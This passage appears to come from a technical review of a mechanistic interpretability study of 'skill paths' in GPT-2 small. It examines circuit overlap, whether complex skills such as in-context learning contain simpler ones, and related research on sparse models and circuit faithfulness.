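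Kumar and colleagues consider a circuit specific if it beats random components. This is the standard that Chen and colleagues' paths meet, and it is weaker than Li and Subramani's. The skill-path method has at least two settings, the pruning threshold and the frequency threshold, that play a similar role to the size limit. Reporting the removal results over a range of both would show whether those results depend on one choice of thresholds.

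### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several sets of paths could also explain one skill equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument depends on the huge number of possible circuits. If four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an answer's logit, keeping the edges that add 1 and 4 gives the same total as keeping those that add 2 and 3. With thousands of edges, near matches are unavoidable, and small differences don't matter as long as the right answer keeps the highest logit.

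This proof is about what faithfulness can establish. It does not show that the model has two mechanisms, because two selections of edges might reach the same total even though the model always uses all four edges.

Other evidence comes from cases small enough to check completely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on toy tasks. Several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The paper itself tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. In one of its studies, zeroing neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

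Networks trained on the same task can also learn different solutions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are always right, but the smallest set of units that carries the answer has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A skill graph from one copy of GPT-2 small may therefore not describe another copy trained from a different random start.

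Even within a single model, the extracted circuit can depend on the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research on the IOI task in which different sentence templates produced different circuits, which fell into families. Chen and colleagues sensibly count paths over many inputs, which keeps what the examples have in common. But if a skill has two families of circuits, the clustering step could discard the samples from one family as not using the skill.

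In the preprint, Chen and colleagues changed the order in which their search tested edges, but the results they report conflict. They say three alternative orders gave graphs that differed from the default by only 14 to 27 edges, which would be reassuring. They also say the different orders deleted between 68% and 70% of the edges, which implies differences of several hundred.

The choice of pruning method may matter more than the order. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Chen and colleagues extracted skill paths with five pruning methods, so they could make the same comparison by measuring how much the five induction graphs overlap.

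## Whether complex skills contain the paths of simpler ones

Chen and colleagues use skill paths to test two conjectures about language models, which they call stratification and inclusiveness. Stratification is the idea that simple skills sit in shallow layers and complex skills in deeper ones. Inclusiveness is the idea that complex skills form on top of the paths of simpler ones, so that the induction path contains the previous-token path and the in-context learning path contains both. Earlier researchers had found signs of each but had not measured them path by path.

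### Where the paths arrive

Chen and colleagues locate a skill by finding the layers that contain its key receivers. They place the previous-token skill in layers 0 to 2, induction in layers 0 to 6, and in-context learning in nearly all layers.

Their own lists don't quite fit this. Two of the 14 key receivers for the previous-token skill and two of the 11 for induction are in layer 11, the final layer. The preprint mentions that all the skills share this layer, but the 2026 paper omits the remark, and both versions plot only layers 1 to 10. About a quarter of the previous-token paths listed in the preprint end in layer 11, and one of those starts in layer 10. The skills don't all use the same heads in layer 11, since film-review paths converge on the eighth to eleventh and previous-token paths converge on the first.

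Some ordering is unavoidable, because an induction head can only use previous-token information that an earlier layer has written. The rest of the ordering may partly reflect the samples. Previous-token samples are two tokens long, whereas in-context learning prompts contain several worked examples, which give later layers more to process regardless of the skill. Looking for previous-token paths in longer texts would be a fairer comparison and might well change the result. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues report that the twelfth head of layer 4 consistently carries information from the preceding token to the current one, which is the previous-token skill. Wang and colleagues gave the same head that role in the IOI circuit. Yet the head is a key receiver for induction and not for the previous-token skill.

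How clearly a skill is limited to particular layers also depends on the pruning method. ACDC, causal scrubbing and DiscoGP (which learns which parts of the graph to keep) find the previous-token skill almost entirely in layers 1 and 2, if layer 11 is ignored. Edge Pruning and EAP give less distinct patterns, although the general order is the same.

### How much the graphs overlap

For inclusiveness, Chen and colleagues compare two graphs, A and B, with the measure

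ovlp(A, B) = (edges of A that are also in B) / (all edges of A)

They apply it to the three skills and to the Greater-Than task, which they expect to use the previous-token skill but not the other two. In each cell below, the first number is for ordinary circuit graphs and the second is for skill graphs. The in-context learning results are for the film-review dataset.

| A, B | ACDC | Edge Pruning | EAP | DiscoGP | Causal scrubbing |
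|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, previous token | 0.19 / 0.74 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.79 | 0.10 / 0.74 |
| In-context learning, previous token | 0.06 / 0.81 | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.05 / 0.68 | 0.07 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| In-context learning, induction | 0.17 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.68 |
| Greater-Than, previous token | 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.18 / 0.67 | 0.09 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.77 | 0.16 / 0.71 |
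| Greater-Than, induction | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.08 |
| Greater-Than, in-context learning | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.13 |

With all five pruning methods, skill graphs overlap heavily where Chen and colleagues expect one skill to contain another, and hardly at all elsewhere. Ordinary circuit graphs overlap little in every case.

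The contrast between the two kinds of graph is harder to interpret. Overlap depends on size, since two random graphs that each keep 10% of the possible edges would share about 10% of their edges. Chen and colleagues don't give the sizes of the circuit graphs. Skill graphs have also passed a frequency filter that circuit graphs haven't, and edges that recur across most inputs for one skill may do so for any skill. Applying the same filter without subtracting the altered texts would show how much of the overlap comes from the filter alone.

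### Which direction the measure runs

If induction contains the previous-token skill, most previous-token edges should be in the induction graph. The measure's value of 0.74 is instead the proportion of induction edges that are in the previous-token graph. These two proportions can differ a great deal. For example, if a simple skill has 100 edges, a complex one has 50, and they share 40, the measure is 0.8, even though the complex skill contains only 40% of the simple skill's edges.

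The published percentages can't be shares of paths. The film-review graph has 589 paths, and 81% of that is 477, but the whole previous-token graph has only 325. Similarly, 74% of the induction graph's 466 paths is 345, which is still more than 325.

The figures are possible if the measure counts distinct edges, since many paths can run through the same edge. They are also possible if the measure runs in the opposite direction, so that 0.74 means 74% of the previous-token graph, or about 240 of its 325 paths, which would be real evidence of inclusion. The paper supports the first reading, because the formal definition in the preprint's appendix counts the edges of A and divides by their number, and both versions of the paper explain 0.74 as the share of induction found in the previous-token skill.

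Counting distinct edges doesn't fully solve the problem. If the previous-token graph has about 325 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.81 requires the film-review graph to have no more than about 400. The preprint lists roughly 140 film-review paths with more than one step and describes the list as complete. That leaves about 450 single-edge paths, each a different edge, which already exceeds the limit of 400. Either the path counts or the overlap figures seem to be wrong, and checking the edge lists in the released code would show which.

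The lists of key receivers allow a rough check in the direction that matters.

| More complex graph | Previous-token receivers that recur (of 14) | Induction receivers that recur (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5 | – |
| In-context learning: film reviews | 4 | 6 |
| In-context learning: counting | 5 | 6 |
| In-context learning: facts | 9 | 6 |
| In-context learning: colours | 2 | 3 |

These counts understate the overlap, because a component that receives ten paths or fewer is not on the lists but may still be in the graph. Even so, the complex skills seem to include the paths of simpler ones only in part, and to a degree that seems to vary from task to task. Only one component, the seventh head of layer 2 followed by the MLP, is a key receiver in all six graphs.

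### What the Greater-Than figures imply

The Greater-Than comparison also shows that the induction graph does not contain every previous-token edge. If it did, it would also contain every edge that Greater-Than shares with the previous-token graph, and Greater-Than's overlap with induction would be at least 0.68, but that overlap is 0.13.

At least 55% of Greater-Than's edges must therefore be in the previous-token graph and missing from the induction graph. The same reasoning applies to in-context learning, and the gap is at least 53 percentage points for every pruning method. The share of the previous-token graph missing from the induction graph depends on the size of the Greater-Than graph, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If the Greater-Than graph had 325 edges, the induction graph would lack about 180 of the previous-token graph's edges, or more than half.

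This conclusion depends only on the definition of the measure and the published overlaps, not on the path counts. Inclusion could still be partial. But Chen and colleagues treat the low overlap between Greater-Than and induction as a sign that the method separates unrelated skills. That low overlap is hard to reconcile with their claim that induction includes the previous-token skill.

### Shared skills or shared machinery

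Even when the graphs overlap, the shared edges may perform general processing rather than the simpler skill. The removal experiment did not rule this out.

The best evidence for this is in the preprint's appendix, where Chen and colleagues check which skill graphs contain the paths that are frequent on the altered texts. The self texts for induction have no previous token, so the model can't be using the previous-token skill. Yet 84% of the frequent paths on these texts are in the previous-token skill graph, as are 76% of those on the background texts. Much of what the method labels as the previous-token skill therefore also operates when the model can't be using that skill.

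The listed paths fit this explanation. Every previous-token path in the preprint starts at a component that includes an MLP, and about half start in layer 0, where UNPACK also found heads that receive high credit on almost any prompt. The samples kept by Chen and colleagues suggest that these paths mainly rejoin split words, which would make them useful in nearly any text.

The comparison also lacks a control skill that doesn't share the previous-token graph, since induction, in-context learning and Greater-Than all overlap with it by at least 0.67. A task that the model can do from the last token alone would provide this control. If its graph also overlapped by 0.7, the shared edges would probably not be specific to the previous-token skill.

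Some evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues compared successful in-context learning prompts with prompts that failed in two ways. When the model answered with a word that wasn't one of the labels, such as "the", the five most affected components were all key receivers of the previous-token skill, and they received 32% to 45% fewer paths. When it chose the wrong label, the losses were smaller (22% to 29%) and occurred in layers 3 to 10. If the early paths were only general machinery, they should matter equally in both cases. The difference suggests they help the model follow the pattern of the examples. But this is only a correlation, and as with the failed induction prompts, the graphs for different answers would probably differ anyway.

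### The sub-skills of IOI

Chen and colleagues say that the skills they found in the IOI task are also nested, with the inhibition skill including the induction skill, which includes the previous-token skill.

The lists of key receivers show a weaker pattern. The induction list includes 5 of the 14 previous-token receivers, the inhibition list includes 5 of the 11 induction receivers, and the name-mover list includes 5 of the 14 inhibition receivers. Some nesting is expected because the heads feed one another in the original circuit.

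The altered text for inhibition has a more basic flaw. Chen and colleagues create it by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, so "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The model now has to suppress "Mary" and answer "John", which requires the same inhibition heads. Since skill paths don't record token positions, the inhibition paths should appear in both graphs, and the subtraction should remove them.

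Some of the listed receivers are also impossible. Chen and colleagues allow edges only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 0 cannot receive a path. Yet five of the key receivers for duplicate detection are in layer 0, as are one for the inhibition skill and one for the name-mover skill.

The lists partly match the heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The name-mover list includes two of the three main name movers, the inhibition list includes only one of the four S-inhibition heads, and the induction list includes none of the four induction heads. The analysis therefore recovers parts of the known circuit but only weakly supports a hierarchy of skills.

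### Reuse in other circuits

Ordinary circuit methods can also find a lot of structure shared between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a version of the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 medium, a model about three times the size of GPT-2 small. In the colour task, the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy the answer. Between these steps, IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the right object.

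Of the 32 heads that rank in the top 2% for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) rank there for both. Some pairs of circuits overlap far less. In GPT-2 small, the Greater-Than and IOI circuits share essentially no heads. The 78% is measured over whole heads, which are a coarser unit than edges, so it can't be compared directly with the overlaps of 0.05 to 0.19 above.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads have the same function in both tasks. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, partly because its inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. Adjusting four heads to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as the IOI circuit predicts. This is better evidence of reuse than overlap alone. But each circuit also has heads that the other lacks, so the result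 shows that the two tasks share parts, not that one contains the other.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested containment directly in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer to perform ten string operations, then found a circuit of individual neurons for each. Copying is the simplest operation. Echoing copies the string and repeats its last symbol, repeating outputs the string twice, swapping exchanges the first and last symbols, and shifting moves the first symbol to the end.

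Inclusiveness requires the other circuits to contain the copy circuit, so the table shows how much of the copy circuit each one contains. It also shows how well each circuit copies when the rest of the model is ablated, and how well the copy circuit does that circuit's task.

| Circuit | Share of copy circuit contained | Its accuracy at copying | Copy circuit's accuracy at its task |
|---|---|---|---|
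| Echo | 0.56 | 83% | 0% |
| Repeat | 0.42 | 90% | 0% |
| Swap | 0.54 | 65% | 16% |
| Shift | 0.55 | 16% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0.57 | 0% | 10% |

The first three rows support inclusion because the more complex circuits can copy, but the copy circuit can't do their tasks. The last row shows that overlap can be a misleading measure of inclusion, because the reverse circuit contains more of the copy circuit than the repeat circuit does, yet it can't copy at all.

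The repeat circuit gets 6% on echoing and the reverse circuit gets 0%, but a circuit with the neurons of both gets 78%. Accuracy at reversing, however, falls from 96% to 10%. Components can therefore behave differently depending on what else is active, so finding all the edges of a simple skill inside a complex one wouldn't guarantee that they still perform it. Mondorf and colleagues add that a circuit's behaviour also depends on the values used to replace missing neurons. When they test a circuit on another task, those values still come from its original task, which may understate its ability at other tasks.

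### Does in-context learning need induction?

The claim that in-context learning contains induction goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Chen and colleagues cite this work, but their prompts instead test whether the model can answer a question after seeing worked examples.

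Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the difference is important. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability the model gave to the right answer.

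The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Induction and function-vector scores are correlated, however, and function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on the worked-example tasks more than ablating random heads did. But when they left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads did little more harm than ablating random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still did a lot of damage when they left the top induction heads intact. On Olsson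 and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

In larger models, the results for worked examples conflict with the idea that in-context learning includes induction. They are less decisive for GPT-2 small, because the gap between the two kinds of head grows with model size, and both had similar effects in the smallest model, Pythia 70M. Induction may therefore be part of in-context learning in GPT-2 small, the only model Chen and colleagues studied, but not in larger ones.

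Yin and Steinhardt's results support a looser form of stratification. Function-vector heads tend to be slightly deeper than induction heads and develop later. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex mechanism. If so, in-context learning would depend on induction during training, but the finished mechanism wouldn't have to contain induction.

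Similar attention patterns can also be misleading. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the heads that contribute most to function vectors attend to the answers in the worked examples, as induction heads would. But *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several of these heads don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Paths through such heads could look like induction on one kind of prompt but not on another.

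Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer model on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, processes in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. The model can predict the next state using what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can infer which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorized probabilities. The paper traces both mechanisms completely.

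Both circuits begin with a layer-1 head that attends to the previous state. In the first, an induction head then finds earlier occurrences of the current state. In the second, the layer-2 head averages over the whole sequence:

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), for i = 1 to n

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here λ is the first MLP's representation of a pair of neighbouring states, and φₙ, called a task vector, is the average of these representations. The second MLP, ψ, combines the task vector with the current state sₙ to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the model's predictions followed the second chain's probabilities.

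With fewer than about 94 training chains, the model learned to recognise chains without forming an induction head. With more chains, it formed an induction head, but for up to an estimated 7,000 chains it would eventually switch to the task vector if training continued. A simplified version of the task-vector circuit could also learn to predict sequences from new chains, given enough capacity and varied training data. At least in this setting, then, in-context learning doesn't require induction, either as a component or as a step towards it.

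Both circuits use previous-state attention, which supports half of the inclusion claim. Early in training, though, the model used an even simpler circuit that only counted how often each state had appeared and needed no previous-state attention.

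## What a smaller description gains and loses

A skill graph that includes some general-purpose components could still be useful if it is short enough to read and helps researchers predict or change what the model does.

### How small a skill graph is

The skill graphs contain between 325 and 622 paths. How compact that is depends on the number of edges in the full graph, and the preprint supports two different totals. Chen and colleagues report there that they considered 6,875 edges, which equals

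11 × 25 × 25

or the number of edges between the 25 functional components of each layer and those of the next layer. But their definition and their search algorithm let a component send an edge to any later layer, which gives

66 × 25 × 25 = 41,250

The larger total fits the paper's results better, since some of the listed paths go straight from layer 0 to layer 11. If each of the 466 induction paths were a single edge, the induction graph would contain 6.8% of the smaller total or 1.1% of the larger one.

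A skill graph is small compared with the pruned graphs it comes from, which stay large because the preprint's pruning is mild. In a test on 1,000 short texts, pruning deleted 69% of the edges, which would leave about 12,800 of 41,250. But a skill graph isn't small by the standards of circuit graphs. ACDC's graph for the Greater-Than task had only 68 edges.

Many of the paths have only two components, and the scoring favours short ones. A path counts for an input only if all its edges survive pruning on that input. If each edge survived on 90% of inputs, independently of the others, a chain of four edges would survive on about 66% (0.9⁴). The preprint lists 15 induction chains with three components, which score between 0.60 and 0.63. These scores are below its default induction threshold of 0.7, so the default induction graph would consist entirely of single edges. Chains are more common in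 the film-review graph, where some have four components and all the listed ones score at least 0.8.

The size is also sensitive to the threshold. The preprint's list of about 90 previous-token paths has no score below 0.70, although the default threshold for that skill is 0.6. If the list omits paths that score between 0.6 and 0.7, that would explain why it is so much shorter than the reported 325, and raising the threshold by 0.1 would remove nearly three quarters of the graph.

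### What the threshold removes

Skill graphs aren't meant to reproduce the model's output, because they leave out the background and self effects. Raising the threshold δ also makes them less able to reproduce it. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues raised δ from 0 to 0.9 and measured how often the skill graph gave the original answer. Only δ = 0 guaranteed full faithfulness. Above 0.7 the graph could almost never recover the answer, and above 0.9 almost nothing was left of the graph.

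At a threshold of δ = 0, a path enters the graph if it passes the subtraction test on a single input, so the subtraction removes very little. A higher threshold removes paths that also appear in the altered texts, as intended, but it removes paths that only some inputs need too, such as one that copies names and another that copies numbers. The fall in accuracy doesn't show how much each kind of removal contributes.

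Chen and colleagues justify their default values of δ, which range from 0.6 to 0.8, using the KL divergence between the skill graph and the model. As δ rises, the divergence is steady, changes sharply, levels off, and changes sharply again as the last paths disappear. The defaults lie on the second level stretch, which they consider the best balance between faithfulness and sparsity. The exact choice of δ makes little difference there, but the graph may still be far from the model.

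### Keeping only the top token

In the preprint, much of the loss occurs before the threshold applies. Chen and colleagues report that the pruned graph already has a KL divergence of about 10 from the full model. If P is the model's probability for each token t and Q is the graph's, then

KL = Σₜ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Assigning the same probability to all 50,257 tokens would give a divergence of at most ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, and only if the model put all its probability on one token. By this measure, a divergence of 10 is about as bad as a uniform guess.

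The graph can still give the right answer because the preprint's pruning preserves only the top-ranked token. Suppose the model gives "lesson" a probability of 40% and splits the other 60% among the remaining tokens. A graph could give "lesson" nearly 100% and the others a combined 2 in 100 million, split in the same proportions. The divergence would be about 10, but the graph would count as faithful because "lesson" would still rank first.

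Stricter requirements leave much less to prune.

| Tokens that must keep their rank | Edges deleted |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 69% |
| Top 2 | 32% |
| Top 5 | 14% |
| Top 10 | 2% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of GPT-2 small. The figures also suggest that nearly every edge affects the order of some likely tokens, so the pruned graph is sparse mainly because it has to preserve so little. The 2026 paper prunes by KL divergence, which should keep its graphs closer to the model.

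### What the search costs

Each search takes O(L²N²) model runs. The preprint's appendix describes about 56,000 samples, each with three texts that need their own search. With 41,250 edges per search and one run per edge, that is about 7 billion runs of GPT-2 small, or 80 days at 1,000 runs a second. The 2026 paper needs a tenth as many searches because it groups the samples in tens, but each run processes ten texts.

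The compute needed for a search rises steeply with model size. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The same decomposition would give it 65 functional components per layer and about 2.1 million edges, 51 times as many as GPT-2 small has. Each run would also take about 65 times as much compute, so one search would need roughly 3,300 times as much in total.

A faster pruning method such as EAP would avoid most of this computation. Chen and colleagues found similar overlaps between skills with EAP, so the computation required isn't a fundamental obstacle. But they tested only GPT-2 small, and another path method, IPE, did poorly on the larger Qwen 2.5.

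### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are small from the start, instead of searching an ordinary model for a small description. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

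They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when everything outside it was replaced with average values. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, which makes it much smaller than a head or an MLP. Each edge is one nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance.

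The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening mark, one indicating that it is a quotation mark and the other indicating which kind.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

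This explanation is far more complete than a list of key receivers. But even this simple skill isn't a single chain, because one route feeds the head's key and another feeds its value, as in induction.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

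The sparse models used for these explanations take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

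Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with small networks called bridges to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect.

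Sparse circuits may not require retraining the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the computations of existing models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent activations with only a few active units at a time.

### Small circuits that mislead

A circuit can be small and easy to interpret without showing how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and found that their circuits were smaller than those in dense models on most of the tests. But the pruning also found circuits for a nonsensical task.

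The real task was to continue prompts such as "when Rita ..." with the right pronoun, and the circuit for it needed about 10 nodes. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these prompts right, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the original model got 81% of those prompts right.

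Part of the problem is that a pruned circuit writes less to the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Drori also replaced the removed nodes' values with zeros instead of the averages Gao and colleagues used, because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against pruning for size alone than against weight-sparse training.

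Shortening a path can also hide the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose mechanism is known. The transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that has the same output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter test to prevent this kind of error. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and train the pieces so that only a few matter on any input. The output must stay roughly the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to change it the most. If two pieces contribute 3 and −3 to a logit, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. This test would detect both pieces, which an ordinary ablation could miss.

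The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and used what they learned to edit by hand how it predicts words about emotions. This model is much smaller than current ones, but the faithfulness test addresses a problem that skill paths share. A skill graph without such a test has even less protection against misleading omissions.

### Diagnosing errors

The main practical use that Chen and colleagues propose for skill paths is explaining why a model fails. They compare how many skill paths arrive at each component when the model succeeds and when it fails:

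absence rate = (paths when correct − paths when incorrect) / (paths when correct)

For prompts where GPT-2 small failed to continue a repeated pattern, the five highest rates were between 0.26 and 0.37. Four of the five components with these rates are in layer 2, and all five are key receivers for the previous-token skill. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model didn't pass on which token came before B, so the induction step had nothing to match.

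The hypothesis is reasonable, but so far the evidence is only a correlation, since the graphs for two different answers would probably differ anyway. Chen and colleagues also selected the five largest differences among all the components. Splitting the successful prompts into two random groups would show how large such differences can be by chance.

An intervention would provide better evidence. A researcher could take a prompt on which induction fails, restore the messages along the missing paths from a similar prompt on which it succeeds, and check whether the model now answers B. Restoring the same number of other paths should not have that effect. Chen and colleagues say they can't yet explain why some samples fail to trigger a skill.

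*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that detects faulty reasoning steps from the structure of their attribution graphs. The structural patterns that indicated errors differed between kinds of reasoning task. Changing individual features the analysis had identified corrected some of the model's errors, which is evidence that those features influenced the result.

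Prediction alone is weaker evidence. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses a classifier based on attribution graphs to judge whether a line of generated code is correct. The classifier's inputs include the number of active features and error nodes, but also the model's confidence in its next token, so a fair test of the graph's value would compare this classifier with one that uses only confidence.

A compact circuit selected for explaining a model's correct answers may leave out components needed to explain its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines cases where the model gets the IOI task wrong. The hand-found circuit often fails to reproduce these wrong answers, but restoring a few omitted components recovers many of them with little effect on the correct ones. Skill graphs could have the same weakness, especially since Chen and colleagues discarded samples on which the relevant paths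 scored low.

### Editing a model through its circuits

A small circuit could also help researchers change a model without retraining all of it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts models to languages with little training data by updating only the attention heads in a task's circuit. In a one-billion-parameter model, the circuits contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads, and training them updated about 2.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

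Finding a new circuit for every edit would take a lot of work, so it is useful to find structure that can be reused. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares the circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large and finds they overlap much more than random sets of the same size. It suggests saving representative circuits as starting points for later edits. Skill paths would suit this purpose because they already record what recurs across inputs.

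Components that recur across inputs may also serve other skills, so changing them could have side effects. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) proposes that editing one reasoning pattern disturbs another more when their circuits are more alike, and tests this by fine-tuning a model on one pattern and measuring the change in the others. If the same holds for skill paths, editing the edges that induction shares with in-context learning would be a poor way to change induction alone.

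Locating a behaviour also does not guarantee that an edit there will work. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that where causal tracing locates a fact barely predicts where an edit to it will succeed. Causal tracing restores activations in a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the answer, so it tests influence more directly than counting how often a path survives pruning.
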